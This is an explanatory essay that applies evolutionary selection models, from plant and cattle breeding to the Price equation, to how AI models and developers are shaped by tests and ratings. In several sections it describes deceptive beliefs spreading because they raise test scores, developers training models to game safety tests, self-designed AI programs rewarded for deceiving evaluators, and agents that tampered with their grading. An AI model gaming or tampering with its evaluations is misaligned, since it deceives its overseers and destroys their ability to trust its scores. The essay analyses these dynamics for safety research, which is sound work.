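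In *Real-time divergent evolution in plants driven by pollinators*, Gervasi and Schiestl (2017) tested how two pollinators select for traits in one population of field mustard. Bumblebees pollinated some lines and hoverflies pollinated others. The bumblebee lines became taller and more fragrant, while the hoverfly lines became shorter, gave off less of some scents and increasingly pollinated themselves.

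In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) checked how well Lande's equation accounts for the results. They estimated G from a separate experiment and β from the nine generations of pollination. For the bumblebee lines, the equation correctly predicted the change in height and in nine of twelve scent compounds, but overestimated the growth in flower size. Three of the scents increased even though the bees had selected directly against them, because plants inherited those scents together with traits that the bees favoured. The equation did worse for the hoverfly lines. Most of its predictions were too uncertain to distinguish from no change, and those for flower size were in the wrong direction.

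Selecting dairy cattle for milk reduced their fertility, an important trait that breeders had neglected. American breeders selected Holstein cows heavily for milk between 1964 and 2004. According to *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, annual yield per cow rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, while cows came to take about 30 days longer to conceive. The University of Minnesota kept an unselected line in the same conditions as a selected one. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected line, so better feed or a change in farming cannot explain the decline in fertility.

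Breeders also favoured lean, angular cows because they looked as if they gave more milk, according to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*. Good body condition supports fertility and is roughly the opposite of angularity, so this preference probably made the decline worse.

In 1994, Denmark, Finland and Sweden added fertility to the index they use to choose breeding animals. *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population* reports that the inherited fertility of their Holstein bulls has since improved, even though the heritability of most fertility traits is below 5%. Norwegian Red cattle, whose breeders had included fertility for decades, mostly escaped the worldwide decline in fertility between 1985 and 2005. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the Minnesota experiment because the countries and breeds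 differ in many other ways, but they support the same conclusion.

Selecting for milk can raise or lower fertility, depending on the genetic markers used. *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* compared selection on different sets of markers in a simulation of 50 generations. Selecting on markers that raise milk yield but harm fertility lowered the fertility score by about 5.3 points a generation, while selecting on markers that help both raised it by about 9.1. Selecting for milk alone raised fertility slightly. A proxy's side effects depend on how traits covary in the particular population, so a side effect found in one family of AI models may be absent from another.

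A proxy can also go wrong by giving an individual credit for what it takes from others. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, the hens that lay the most eggs in a coop are often the ones that peck and injure their neighbours, so breeding from them can reduce the coop's total output. The poultry geneticist William Muir kept families of hens in nine-bird cages and chose whole families for breeding by their joint performance. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. An AI sales agent scored on its own sales might raise its score by taking customers from the company's other agents. Scoring the whole team together would remove that advantage. *From Firms to Computation* adapts the Price equation to such cases by separating selection between groups from selection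 within them.

### When there is no better variant

Even with a better proxy, a company can select only among the variants that exist. Suppose the company shuts down its candid assistant and then begins to audit. Every remaining assistant has an accuracy of 0.4, so accuracy has no variance and cannot covary with fitness. Selection therefore leaves average accuracy at 0.4, however strong it is and whatever weight the company gives to the audit. If another flattering version scores 0.45, selection can raise the average to 0.45 at most. Retraining could raise it further, through the transmission term.

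Strong selection on a bad proxy makes this problem more likely. At strength 10 with no audit, the candid assistant has only 0.04% of the traffic after five rounds, and a company might well stop paying to keep it running. Zu and colleagues found a similar loss in mustard plants bred to be taller. After three generations, the heritable variance in height had fallen from about 23 to 2.8 square centimetres, leaving little for further selection to act on. The plants bred to be shorter kept about as much variance as before. In another experiment, as the title of *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size* indicates, selection for larger and for smaller bodies changed body size in only one direction.

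A lack of variation also limits the damage from a bad proxy. If a model corrects a user's mistake in 99.9% of its answers, there are few answers agreeing with the mistake for the reward to amplify. Shapira and colleagues show that, for a given difference in average multiplier, the share of agreeing answers shifts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the initial share. That product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.001.

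### Predicting how a model's values change

One researcher tested the breeders' approach on language models in a five-week project. The researcher fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have a particular value, either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code. In each of several rounds of selection, the model wrote six candidate answers to each question. A judge, usually another model, compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred. The researcher trained the model on those two, then used separate questions to measure the value again before the next round.

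The forecast multiplies the spread, which is the standard deviation of the value among the candidates, by the agreement, which is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the value. The product is the expected selection differential, the difference in average value between the answers the judge keeps and all the candidates. If the spread is 0.3 and the agreement is 0.5, the kept answers should score about 0.15 higher than the average candidate. The simple product works partly because the best two of six draws from a bell curve average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to one. The researcher then predicted that training would move the model all the way to the average of the kept answers, which amounts to assuming a heritability of one.

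Across 340 rounds, this last prediction missed the model's next value by an average of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for a prediction of no change. The product of spread and agreement accounted for 80% of the variance in the selection differentials. This close match is partly a result of the method, because the researcher calculated agreement from scores that the judge had already given.

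In a harder test, the researcher measured everything in the first round and used those measurements to predict the values at the end of the run. The predictions were off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. After the researcher added random noise to the model, 89% of the final values fell inside ranges meant to contain 80% of them, so the ranges were somewhat too wide.

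The researcher also intervened in two runs. In one, the candidates had become so alike that the value had stopped moving. Adding answers from the original model made the candidates varied again, and the value began to move in the direction the judge preferred. In the other, a model had become almost entirely risk-seeking, and the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always selected the least risky answer. The model then became less risk-seeking. This is direct evidence, though from only one run, that changing the proxy can reverse which behaviour spreads.

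The experiment covered two small models, short runs and one simple training method. Its measure of insecure code scored the model's descriptions of its own coding habits, not the code it wrote. The forecasts went wrong mainly because the same judge's preferences became more or less correlated with the value as training changed the candidates. In some sets of runs that differed only in their random numbers, this was enough to make the value rise in some runs and fall in others.

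## Tests that change in response to the models they select

Selecting and retraining AI models changes the answers they give, so a test that identified the best models last year may be poor at identifying the best of their successors. The people who run the test can replace its questions or get better at marking the answers. Developers and users can also adjust, by improving or by learning what the test rewards. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research mostly ignores such adjustments, because it measures progress on benchmarks that stay the same however a system exploits them.

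### A simulated test and the beliefs it rewards

Each belief in Eicher's simulated AI models has a true value and a test signal, which contributes to the model's score. The correlation between the two, ρ, represents how well the evaluator can tell good beliefs from harmful ones. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive but it does harm. When ρ is 0.8, about 10% of beliefs start out deceptive.

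In every generation the models take a test. Each question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score on it is the average test signal of those beliefs, weighted by how strongly the question activates each one. The score does not depend on the beliefs' true value. Suppose a question activates two beliefs equally, a useful one with a signal of 0.3 and a harmful one with a signal of 0.9. The model scores 0.6, but would have scored 0.3 without the harmful belief. A model's fitness is its average score over all the questions that activate any of its beliefs.

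The simulation then picks parents for the next generation at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × fitness), where β is the selection strength. At β = 15, a model with fitness 0.1 higher than another's has about 4.5 times as many children on average. A child copies its parent's beliefs exactly, except in runs with mutation, where random beliefs from a common pool replace some of the copied ones.

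With a fixed test and no mutation, the outcome depended mostly on ρ. When ρ was 0, the deceptive share rose from about 25% to 35% on average. The test tends to remove beliefs with negative signals, and half of the beliefs with positive signals are harmful. When ρ was 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. Selection strength affected the speed of change much more than the result. The average final deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21% across all the strengths Eicher tried.

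Eicher next drew the beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs averaged 0.7 in both signal and true value. Neutral ones averaged 0.2 in signal and 0.1 in true value, and deceptive ones averaged 0.7 in signal but −0.7 in true value. The test does not separate typical benign beliefs from typical deceptive ones, so both displace neutral beliefs. The deceptive share of beliefs rose from 10% to 32% in one setup and from 50% to 55% in another. When the three clusters were equal in size, the final models did about as much harm as good.

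The rise from 10% to 32% is less dramatic than it looks, because the two figures count different things. The 10% is the size of one cluster, while the 32% includes every harmful belief with a positive signal from any cluster, including some neutral beliefs that are slightly harmful by chance. As an illustration, if signals and values varied independently within each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other two clusters were equally large, about 24% of all beliefs would count as deceptive from the start.

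Under strong selection (β = 15), the average test score reached 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. True value did not improve, and with mutation it was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058). Mutation kept producing beliefs with high signals, and the test rewarded deceptive ones as readily as benign ones.

### New questions and better marking

In the last version of the simulation, Eicher compared several changes with a baseline that had a fixed test and no mutation. Updating the questions alone, for instance to target common deceptive beliefs, lowered average true value by 0.060 and had no clear effect on test scores.

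Eicher suggests that the new questions may have temporarily disrupted the population. Another possible explanation is the scoring rule. A question aimed at a deceptive belief activates it, but the belief still has a positive signal, so the model scores higher for holding it. Similarly, adding more business plans to a flattery test doesn't help a regulator if the graders still mark flattering answers as helpful.

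Another change gradually raised ρ, as if the evaluator were getting better at recognising harm. This change alone cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. True value rose by 0.048, which fell just short of statistical significance after Eicher corrected for the number of comparisons. Test scores fell by 0.101, which he describes as economically destructive. But some of that fall may only reflect stricter marking, because raising ρ changes the signals themselves so that harmful beliefs score lower.

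Eicher got the best results by combining new questions, better marking and mutation. True value rose by 0.122 and the deceptive share fell by 0.087. Test scores fell by 0.006, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.554), so his results do not support his conclusion that the combination also improved them.

He attributes the success to synergy among the three changes, but he tested them only individually and all together, not in pairs. Mutation and better marking might account for the whole gain, because better marking can select only among existing beliefs and mutation supplies new ones. The new questions may have added nothing or even reduced the gain, since they lowered true value when used alone. A run with mutation, better marking and the old questions would help settle this.

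A more serious limitation is that Eicher programmed the evaluator to improve regardless of what the models do, although the questions in his simulation do respond to the population. In reality, models trained against a better evaluator might find new ways to look good, which would lower ρ again. He proposes an extension in which models actively seek high scores at the expense of true value. For now, the simulation supports only the claim that better detection of harm helps if someone can achieve it. Penalties for harmful behaviour have the same limitation, because an evaluator can punish only the harm it detects.

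### Models that change the data used to judge them

A test can change even if nobody edits it. User ratings, for example, depend on users' tastes, which may depend on the assistant they have been using. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the outcome. If a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it predicts that they will probably default, the rate makes default more likely.

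In the framework of "Performative Prediction", each model θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ), once people use it. Developers fit a new model to the data the last one produced, deploy it, collect new data and repeat. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model.

Suppose a company measures its assistant's praise on a scale from 0 to 1. Users accustomed to no praise want a level of 0.2, and each 0.1 of praise they get used to raises the level they want by 0.05. The company keeps retraining the assistant to match what its current users want. The praise level starts at 0, rises to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, and settles at 0.4. The company then sees no reason in the ratings to change anything, although users want twice as much praise as they did at first. If each 0.1 of praise instead raised the desired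 level by 0.12, praise would climb to the top of the scale.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to settle. It applies when the loss, the measure of a model's error, has no sudden changes of slope and curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most

εβ/γ.

Here ε is the sensitivity, the furthest that the data can move when the model moves by one unit. β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. (This β is unrelated to Eicher's selection strength.) If ε is less than γ/β, the factor is below 1 and retraining converges on a single stable model. In the praise example, with squared error as the loss, β equals γ and the factor is 0.5, so about a thousandth of the initial distance remains after ten rounds.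 With a factor of 0.95, about 60% could remain.

If the sensitivity is too high, retraining may never settle. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that the condition does not cover decisions based on a cut-off, such as treating only patients whose predicted risk is above a certain level. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 50%, the treatment always works, and everyone falls ill without it. If the model predicts a risk of 100% for everyone, the doctors treat everyone and nobody falls ill. The retrained model therefore predicts 0%, the doctors treat nobody, and everyone falls ill. The next model predicts 100% again. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract example that alternates endlessly in the same way. A pass mark on an AI safety test is also a cut-off, so small changes in a model could have large effects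 on who uses it and what data come back.

A developer can deal with this problem by retraining repeatedly and choosing at random among the resulting models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that this mixture of models approaches a form of stability, however the data respond. But according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops*, methods of this kind had required developers to deploy many models, which would be difficult for a company that releases only a few a year.

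Several companies may also retrain their models on data that one another's models have influenced. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) shows that if each round without training errors would multiply the models' distance from equilibrium by at most α, and errors move the models by at most η per round, the models end up within η/(1 − α) of the equilibrium. Strong feedback can therefore magnify small training errors. When η is 0.01, the bound is 0.02 for an α of 0.5 and 0.2 for an α of 0.95.

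A stable model need not be the best one available. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error when we judge each possible model on the data that it would produce. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but their equations also apply to loans. Suppose that half of a bank's applicants are safer and half riskier. If the predictions had no effect, 70% of the safer group and 30% of the riskier group would repay. When the bank moves its predictions for the two groups further from 50%, the safer group gets cheaper loans and the riskier group gets more expensive ones, so the actual repayment rates move apart by a fifth as much.

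Retraining leads the bank to predict that 75% of the safer group and 25% of the riskier group will repay, and those shares do repay. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, but the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its mean squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its more extreme predictions make borrowers easier to predict, partly by pushing more of the riskier ones into default. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the sensitivity is low.

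Stability and optimality depend only on error as measured on the data, not on true value. In the praise example, the assistant at 0.4 is both stable and optimal, even if its users would be better off at 0.2. Trivedi and colleagues describe a similar scenario in radiology, in which junior doctors learn from an AI system's annotations, senior doctors lose practice, and the system learns from the doctors' confirmations. The doctors and the system could come to agree almost perfectly while missing the same tumours.

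### When gaming, improvement or cycles result

The convergence condition depends on how far the data move, regardless of why people respond. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models the incentives directly, using bank loans as an example. The model also applies, at least roughly, to a safety test that a developer can pass either by improving the assistant or by training it to recognise the questions.

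Sound applicants would repay a loan, and they can either apply as they are or pay 5 units to strengthen their application. Risky applicants would default unless they pay 5 units to improve their finances enough to repay. They can instead fake an improvement for 1 unit. A loan is worth 50 to any applicant. A bank gains 10 if the borrower repays, loses 50 if the borrower defaults, and gets nothing if it rejects the applicant. Banks choose between a moderate and a strict threshold. The share of each strategy follows the replicator equation, with payoff as fitness.

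In the baseline version, moderate banks accept everyone, including fakers. Strict banks reject fakers, but they also reject sound applicants who have not strengthened their applications and risky applicants who have honestly improved. At either kind of bank, risky applicants therefore get the same decision whether they fake or improve. Faking costs less, so they end up faking. If half of all applicants are sound, a moderate bank then earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50, a loss of 20 per applicant, and moderate banks disappear. Sound applicants end up paying 5 to strengthen their applications for the strict banks. Every starting mixture that Couto and colleagues tried led to this outcome.

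Moderate banks can survive widespread faking only if income from repaid loans covers the losses from fraud, which requires more than 50/(50 + 10), or about 83%, of applicants to be sound. With that share set at 85%, Couto and colleagues found that 15% of the starting mixtures ended with moderate banks and universal faking, and the rest ended with strict banks.

If moderate banks can detect fakes, risky applicants do better by improving once moderate banks make up more than 8% of the market, because an 8% chance of a loan worth 50 covers the extra cost of 4. From 96% of the starting mixtures, the population instead moves to moderate banks and honest improvement, and sound applicants no longer need to strengthen their applications.

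Couto and colleagues consider perfect detection unrealistic, so they also study a version in which moderate banks still accept fakers but strict banks tell rejected applicants how to improve. Strict banks accept applicants who improve and still catch those who fake. From most starting mixtures, both kinds of bank survive and all the risky applicants improve, but sound applicants keep putting resources into strengthening applications that were already good enough.

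If the population starts with many moderate banks and many honest applicants, it cycles instead. When half of the applicants are sound, faking becomes a better choice than honest improvement once more than 92% of banks are moderate. When more than 20% of risky applicants are faking, moderate banks lose more to fraud than strict banks lose by turning away sound applicants, so strict banks spread. As the share of moderate banks drops below 92%, honest improvement becomes the better choice again and faking declines. Once faking falls below 20%, moderate banks recover and the cycle starts over.

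Banks can end up worse off when they adapt faster. Couto and colleagues tested this in the version of their model where rejected applicants get no advice, with 85% of applicants sound and a gain of 20 per repaid loan. When banks and applicants adapted at the same speed, 30% of the starting mixtures ended with moderate banks and universal faking. When banks adapted five times as fast as applicants, 52% did. Once faking is universal under these conditions, moderate banks earn more than strict ones as long as more than 44% of sound applicants have not strengthened their applications. Fast-adapting banks may therefore all become moderate before those applicants respond to the strict ones, and the applicants then have no reason to strengthen their applications. By contrast, a 2021 study by Tijana Zrnic and colleagues found that faster updating by a single decision-maker reduced the risk for both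 sides. Couto and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their own model includes many banks.

Whether AI developers will respond to safety tests by gaming them or by improving their models depends on costs that can't be taken from the loan model, which has illustrative payoffs, only two grades of applicant and a few possible strategies. But the loan model suggests measuring how much cheaper it is to train an AI model to pass than to make it safer, and how often the attempt to game the test fails. If gaming the test saves a developer $4 million and a pass is worth $50 million, an evaluator can remove the advantage by making the gamed model just 8 percentage points less likely to pass than a safer one.

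### AIs that design their successors

AI systems may also design the variants that a test has to evaluate. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) represents this as an endlessly branching tree of programs, each with fixed probabilities of designing various successors. People cannot control those probabilities, but they decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. Biological mutations are small and roughly reversible, whereas a successor in this tree may have little in common with its parent, and no program ever appears twice.

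A program's own fitness matters less in the long run than its *lineage exponent*, the average factor by which its descendants as a whole multiply per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs only successors with a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants all have a fitness of 1.2. A's descendants outnumber B's at first, but B's overtake them in the eighth generation, which a company could not predict from the two programs' own scores alone.

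Average fitness need not rise. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, fitness keeps falling however the company allocates its computing power. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have a ceiling, and every program must have at least some fixed probability of producing a *locked* copy of itself, which makes only identical copies from then on. These copies preserve a good program's fitness even if its other successors fail. They have to keep running and receiving computing power, so archiving a model's weights would not be enough.

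Without the ceiling, a new program can be so fit that its immediate successors vastly outnumber all the older locked copies. If most of those successors are useless, most of the population is useless at that moment. This can happen repeatedly, even while average fitness rises.

Harris then asks when high fitness also means high benefit to people. If the average benefit at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly, the population's expected benefit approaches the average benefit at the highest reachable fitness. That average could still be low. For example, benefit might rise with a test score up to 90 out of 100, then fall as programs start to exploit flaws in the test. Selection would still take the population to 100, past the point of greatest benefit. The result also doesn't cover cases where a single bad program can cause unlimited harm, because even a tiny share of such programs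 could outweigh the good done by the others.

Harris separately shows that if fitness is the sum of a reward for real usefulness and a reward for deceiving evaluators, and some programs can approach the maximum of both, then under the same two conditions selection drives both rewards to their maximum. A trade-off between the two would be worse still, because selection would favour a deceptive program that earns 0.6 for usefulness and 0.7 for deception over an honest one that earns 1.0 for usefulness.

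Harris tentatively recommends basing reproduction on bounded, objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Systems would then gain no advantage by fooling people. He acknowledges that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what the task was for, would remain.

This argument is sound as it applies to deceiving people, but the pressure to deceive could move from the human judge to the automatic one. Eicher's simulation does not require a human evaluator, and deceptive beliefs spread in it purely because they raise the score. The OpenAI agents that tried to fool or tamper with their grading system had no human judge to impress. A fixed automatic test may also be easier for a deceptive program to exploit, because an unexpected result does not trigger closer scrutiny. Harris's model leaves out such contests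 between programs and evaluators, since its programs do not adapt to human behaviour and its fitness function never changes.

Removing human judgement also makes harms easier to miss. In the example of the two assistants, people noticed the harm that didn't show up in the ratings, and their complaints led to a new test. A company that ignored complaints because they were subjective would have kept the flattering assistant. A ceiling on the score can similarly hide differences in safety, because once several variants reach it, the company can no longer use the score to tell which are safer.

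Harris's recommendation is most convincing where passing the test and doing the task are nearly the same. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so an AI system gains little by making a false proof look persuasive. This resembles the loan model with moderate banks that detect fakes. Candour is harder to score because the right answer often depends on what the user needs to hear, so even an automatic test of it would probably have to learn from people's judgements.

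## How rules and organisations are themselves selected

AI companies differ in how they choose which models to keep. One company may use only user ratings, while another pays auditors to check the models' answers first. If the first company grows faster and others imitate it, choosing by ratings spreads too. Selection then acts on companies and their rules as well as on models, and a trait that helps a model spread inside a company may slow the company's own growth.

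### Selection within groups and between them

*Multilevel selection* is selection that acts on individuals and groups at the same time. A trait can become less common within every group and still become more common overall if the groups that have more of it grow faster.

Suppose two companies each run 100 copies of an AI sales agent. Some copies cooperate, and others poach customers from other copies in the same company. Both companies copy agents according to each agent's own sales, so poachers multiply faster than cooperators within each company. But the company with more cooperators makes more money and can run more agents the next year. With invented growth rates, the numbers might change as follows.

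| | Cooperators | Poachers | Share cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Company A, after | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Company B, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Company B, after | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| Both, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both, after | 130 | 100 | 57% |

Cooperation becomes rarer at both companies but more common overall. The Price equation splits the change into two parts:

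w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z)].

Here z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a poacher, and w is the number of copies each agent leaves. W and Z are the averages of w and z at each company, and w̄ is the average of w over all agents, which is 1.15. The first term, which compares the companies, is +0.135. The second, which averages the covariances inside them, is −0.060. Their sum, divided by 1.15, is the rise of 6.5 percentage points.

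The gain doesn't last if the groups stay as they are. If each kind of agent at each company keeps multiplying at the same rate as before, the overall share of cooperators peaks at about 60% after two rounds and drops below half in the fifth. By then company A runs nearly all the agents, and poachers are replacing cooperators there.

Muir avoided this problem with his hens by breeding each new generation from the families that had done best together. His experiment also shows that selection between groups can be deliberate.

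### Selection among sets of rules

*From Firms to Computation* extends the two-part equation to companies in which people and AI systems work together. The trait is now performance, and people also have a fitness, measured for example by their promotions. The equation has separate terms for selection between groups, among the people in each group and among the AI systems. It also has two *cross terms*. The first is the covariance between people's fitness and the performance of the AI systems they work with, which is positive if the most successful staff get the best tools. The second is the covariance between AI systems' fitness and the performance of the people who use them, which is negative if the company gives its most widely used system to its weakest workers.

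*From Firms to Computation* states the cross terms without deriving them, and they don't belong in the equation as written. The Price equation is an identity, so its terms have to add up exactly to the change. In a group of people and AI systems, the change is the sum of a part for the people, a part for the AI systems and a part for the difference between the two types' averages, which leaves no remainder for the cross terms. If everyone works equally with every system, both cross terms are zero. They may still be useful as a measure of how a company matches people with AI systems.

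The framework then treats sets of rules as the competing variants. Across a population of firms, the share r of firms that use rule set j follows the replicator equation,

dr_j/dt = r_j(V_j − V̄),

where V_j is the fitness of the rule set and V̄ is the average over all rule sets. V_j is the benefit of the behaviour that the rules produce, minus the cost of running them. The benefit is a weighted sum of the average performance of people, the average performance of AI systems, and the covariance between the two. The costs include monitoring, enforcement, coordination and keeping the rules up to date.

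The worked example is a prisoner's dilemma with one added rule. If both players cooperate, each goes to jail for one year. If both defect, each gets two years. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the cooperator gets three years. Defecting saves a player one year whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

The added rule is a *graduated sanction*, a penalty that grows with repeated offences. It is one of the principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in communities that manage shared resources well. A player who has defected k times before gets λk extra years in their sentence for a new defection, where λ sets the severity. Once λk exceeds one year, the penalty outweighs the year saved by defecting, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does. With λ = 0.4, this happens after three defections.

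To combine the two parts of the framework, suppose the rule moves everyone from defecting to cooperating, which cuts each sentence from two years to one. If human and AI performance each have a weight of 0.5, the benefit rises by one unit. The rule then spreads among firms if it costs less than one unit to run, and dies out if it costs more, even though everyone cooperates under it. Tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, costs less to run and needs no central monitor, but it has to spread from player to player, and the players bear the losses from retaliating.

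*From Firms to Computation* predicts that AI systems that plan ahead will avoid building up penalties at all, but this doesn't follow from the game as written, because a player is penalised for its record only when it defects again. Against a partner who always cooperates, a far-sighted player would defect at counts of 0, 1 and 2, saving 1, 0.6 and 0.2 years, and then stop. If the count faded with time, as the framework suggests it might, the player could wait and start again. Unlike with human offenders, a company could also retire an AI agent with a bad record and start a fresh copy with a count of zero, so the record would have to apply to the agent's whole lineage rather than to each running copy.

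Nobody has yet measured the quantities the framework needs. The framework gives no values for the weights, the costs of rules or the shares of firms that use them, and it lists measuring the cross terms as an open question. Its case studies are illustrations. Lobster fishers in Maine defend their territories with sanctions that escalate from verbal warnings to destroying gear and finally to exclusion. After absences and protests, Amazon abandoned a scheduling system that had given workers shifts less than eight hours apart. Both cases fit the theory, but testing the replicator equation would require counts of how many organisations adopted and dropped each set of rules.

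### AI as a complement and as a substitute

The way people use AI may also help individuals at their group's expense. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares three strategies for creative work. Some people use no AI. Others use it as a complement, asking for suggestions but producing most of the work themselves. The rest use it as a substitute, letting it produce most of the work.

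In each generation of the simulation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, by an amount that depends on the average error α, but a few surpass the person they copied. The spread of results, β, determines how often that happens. AI reduces both the error and the spread, and substitution reduces them more than complementary use does. People also compare themselves with someone chosen at random and tend to adopt that person's way of using AI if the person is more skilled.

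Individual success depends mainly on the average result, which is 0.577β − α relative to the person copied. The group's long-run progress depends on its rare best results, because the next generation copies those. For a group of N people who all use the same strategy, average skill grows in proportion to

β(0.577 + ln N) − α.

The table gives both quantities for α = 1, β = 0.5 and N = 1,000. As in one of the simulated comparisons, complementary use cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%, while substitution halves both.

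| Use of AI | Average result, relative to the person copied | Growth of the group's skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | −0.36 | 1.37 |

In a mixed population everyone copies the same best person, so substitute users do better on average and their strategy spreads. Once everyone adopts it, skill grows half as fast as under complementary use. In the simulations, populations that started with some substitute users led at first, but those that started with some complementary users overtook them after 18 generations.

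Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. People learned skills only within their own group but sometimes picked up a way of using AI from outsiders. Complementary use could now take over, because its group pulled ahead before substitution arrived and the other groups then imitated it. In a set of 100 runs, this happened only when more than about 90% of encounters were within the group. Complementary use also took over in one displayed run at 85%, but the settings listed for that run give both uses of AI the same gain in accuracy, which contradicts the model's definition of substitution.

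The simulation shows that competition between groups can preserve a strategy that loses within them, but it doesn't show that this is happening with AI. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model of cultural progress lacks strong empirical support, and that AI might speed up learning enough to make up for the lost variety. They recommend keeping boundaries between organisations and training more specialised AI models. Specialised models may matter more than the simulation implies, because it assumes that people's results vary independently even if they all use the same AI. If rival companies rely on one model that makes the same mistakes everywhere, boundaries between the companies preserve less variety.

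### Laboratories that grow by publishing

Competition between groups spreads good habits only if those habits make a group grow. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, argues that academic science often rewards bad ones. Laboratories whose methods produce more publications win more jobs and funding, so their methods spread even if no researcher cheats or intends this.

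Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten of the ideas laboratories test is true. A careful laboratory tests ten ideas a year, detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones. A hasty laboratory tests thirty ideas a year and detects the same share of the true ones, but wrongly confirms 20% of the false ones. If both publish only positive results, the careful laboratory publishes 1.25 papers a year, of which 36% are wrong, and the hasty one publishes 7.8, of which 69% are wrong. If new laboratories copy existing ones in proportion to their publications, the share of laboratories using hasty methods rises from 10% to 41% in one generation and 81% in two.

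Rewarding replication may not be enough to prevent bad science. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) note that in some analyses it persists even when laboratories gain from checking others' results and lose from publishing papers that later fail to replicate. In their own model, laboratories can also spend effort on theory, which can favour good science by helping them choose ideas that are more likely to be true. The model produces better science when laboratories have to choose between better and worse sets of ideas than when they get the better set without effort.

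One way theory could help is by steering laboratories towards ideas that are more likely to be true. If half of the ideas tested by the two invented laboratories were true, only 6% of the careful laboratory's papers and 20% of the hasty one's would be wrong. The hasty laboratory would publish 1.2 times as many papers per idea tested as the careful one, down from 2.1 times.

A funder could also change how laboratories grow. If it allocated funding by lottery among all laboratories, publication counts would no longer affect funding, so hasty methods would stop spreading but wouldn't decline. If it limited the lottery to laboratories that passed a check of their methods, careful methods would spread, provided that laboratories couldn't pass by only appearing careful.

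### Races between developers

AI developers may face a similar pressure if cutting corners on safety makes them faster. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to build a dominant AI system in some field first. A safe developer pays for precautions and works at speed 1. An unsafe one works at a higher speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its gains. The faster developer wins the whole prize, and equally fast ones share it. Developers tend to copy rivals who do better.

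When the prize is close and much larger than the income earned along the way, that income can be ignored. Suppose that s is 1.5 and that a safe developer racing alone would earn 1 unit of prize money per unit of time. A safe developer that races against an unsafe one earns nothing.

| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
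| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

At a risk of 0.2, developers earn more if they all cut corners, and they do. At 0.9 they earn more if they are all safe, and safety spreads. At 0.6 they would also earn more if they were all safe, but each does better by cutting corners, so unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues call this middle range the dilemma zone. It runs from

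p = 1 − 1/s to p = 1 − 1/(3s),

or from 0.33 to 0.78 when s is 1.5. The lower limit is where both developers earn the same whether they are both safe or both unsafe. At the upper limit, safe and unsafe development earn the same against a rival who is equally likely to be either.

Han and colleagues conclude that rules against unsafe development are useful in the dilemma zone, unnecessary above it and potentially harmful below it. But a fine equal to one round's income would not change behaviour in a short race. Their model includes a chance that an unsafe developer is caught and loses that amount, but this chance does not affect either limit of the dilemma zone, because one round's income is tiny compared with the prize. In a long race, income along the way matters more than the prize, and safe development spreads at lower levels of risk, sometimes when developers would earn more by taking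 risks.

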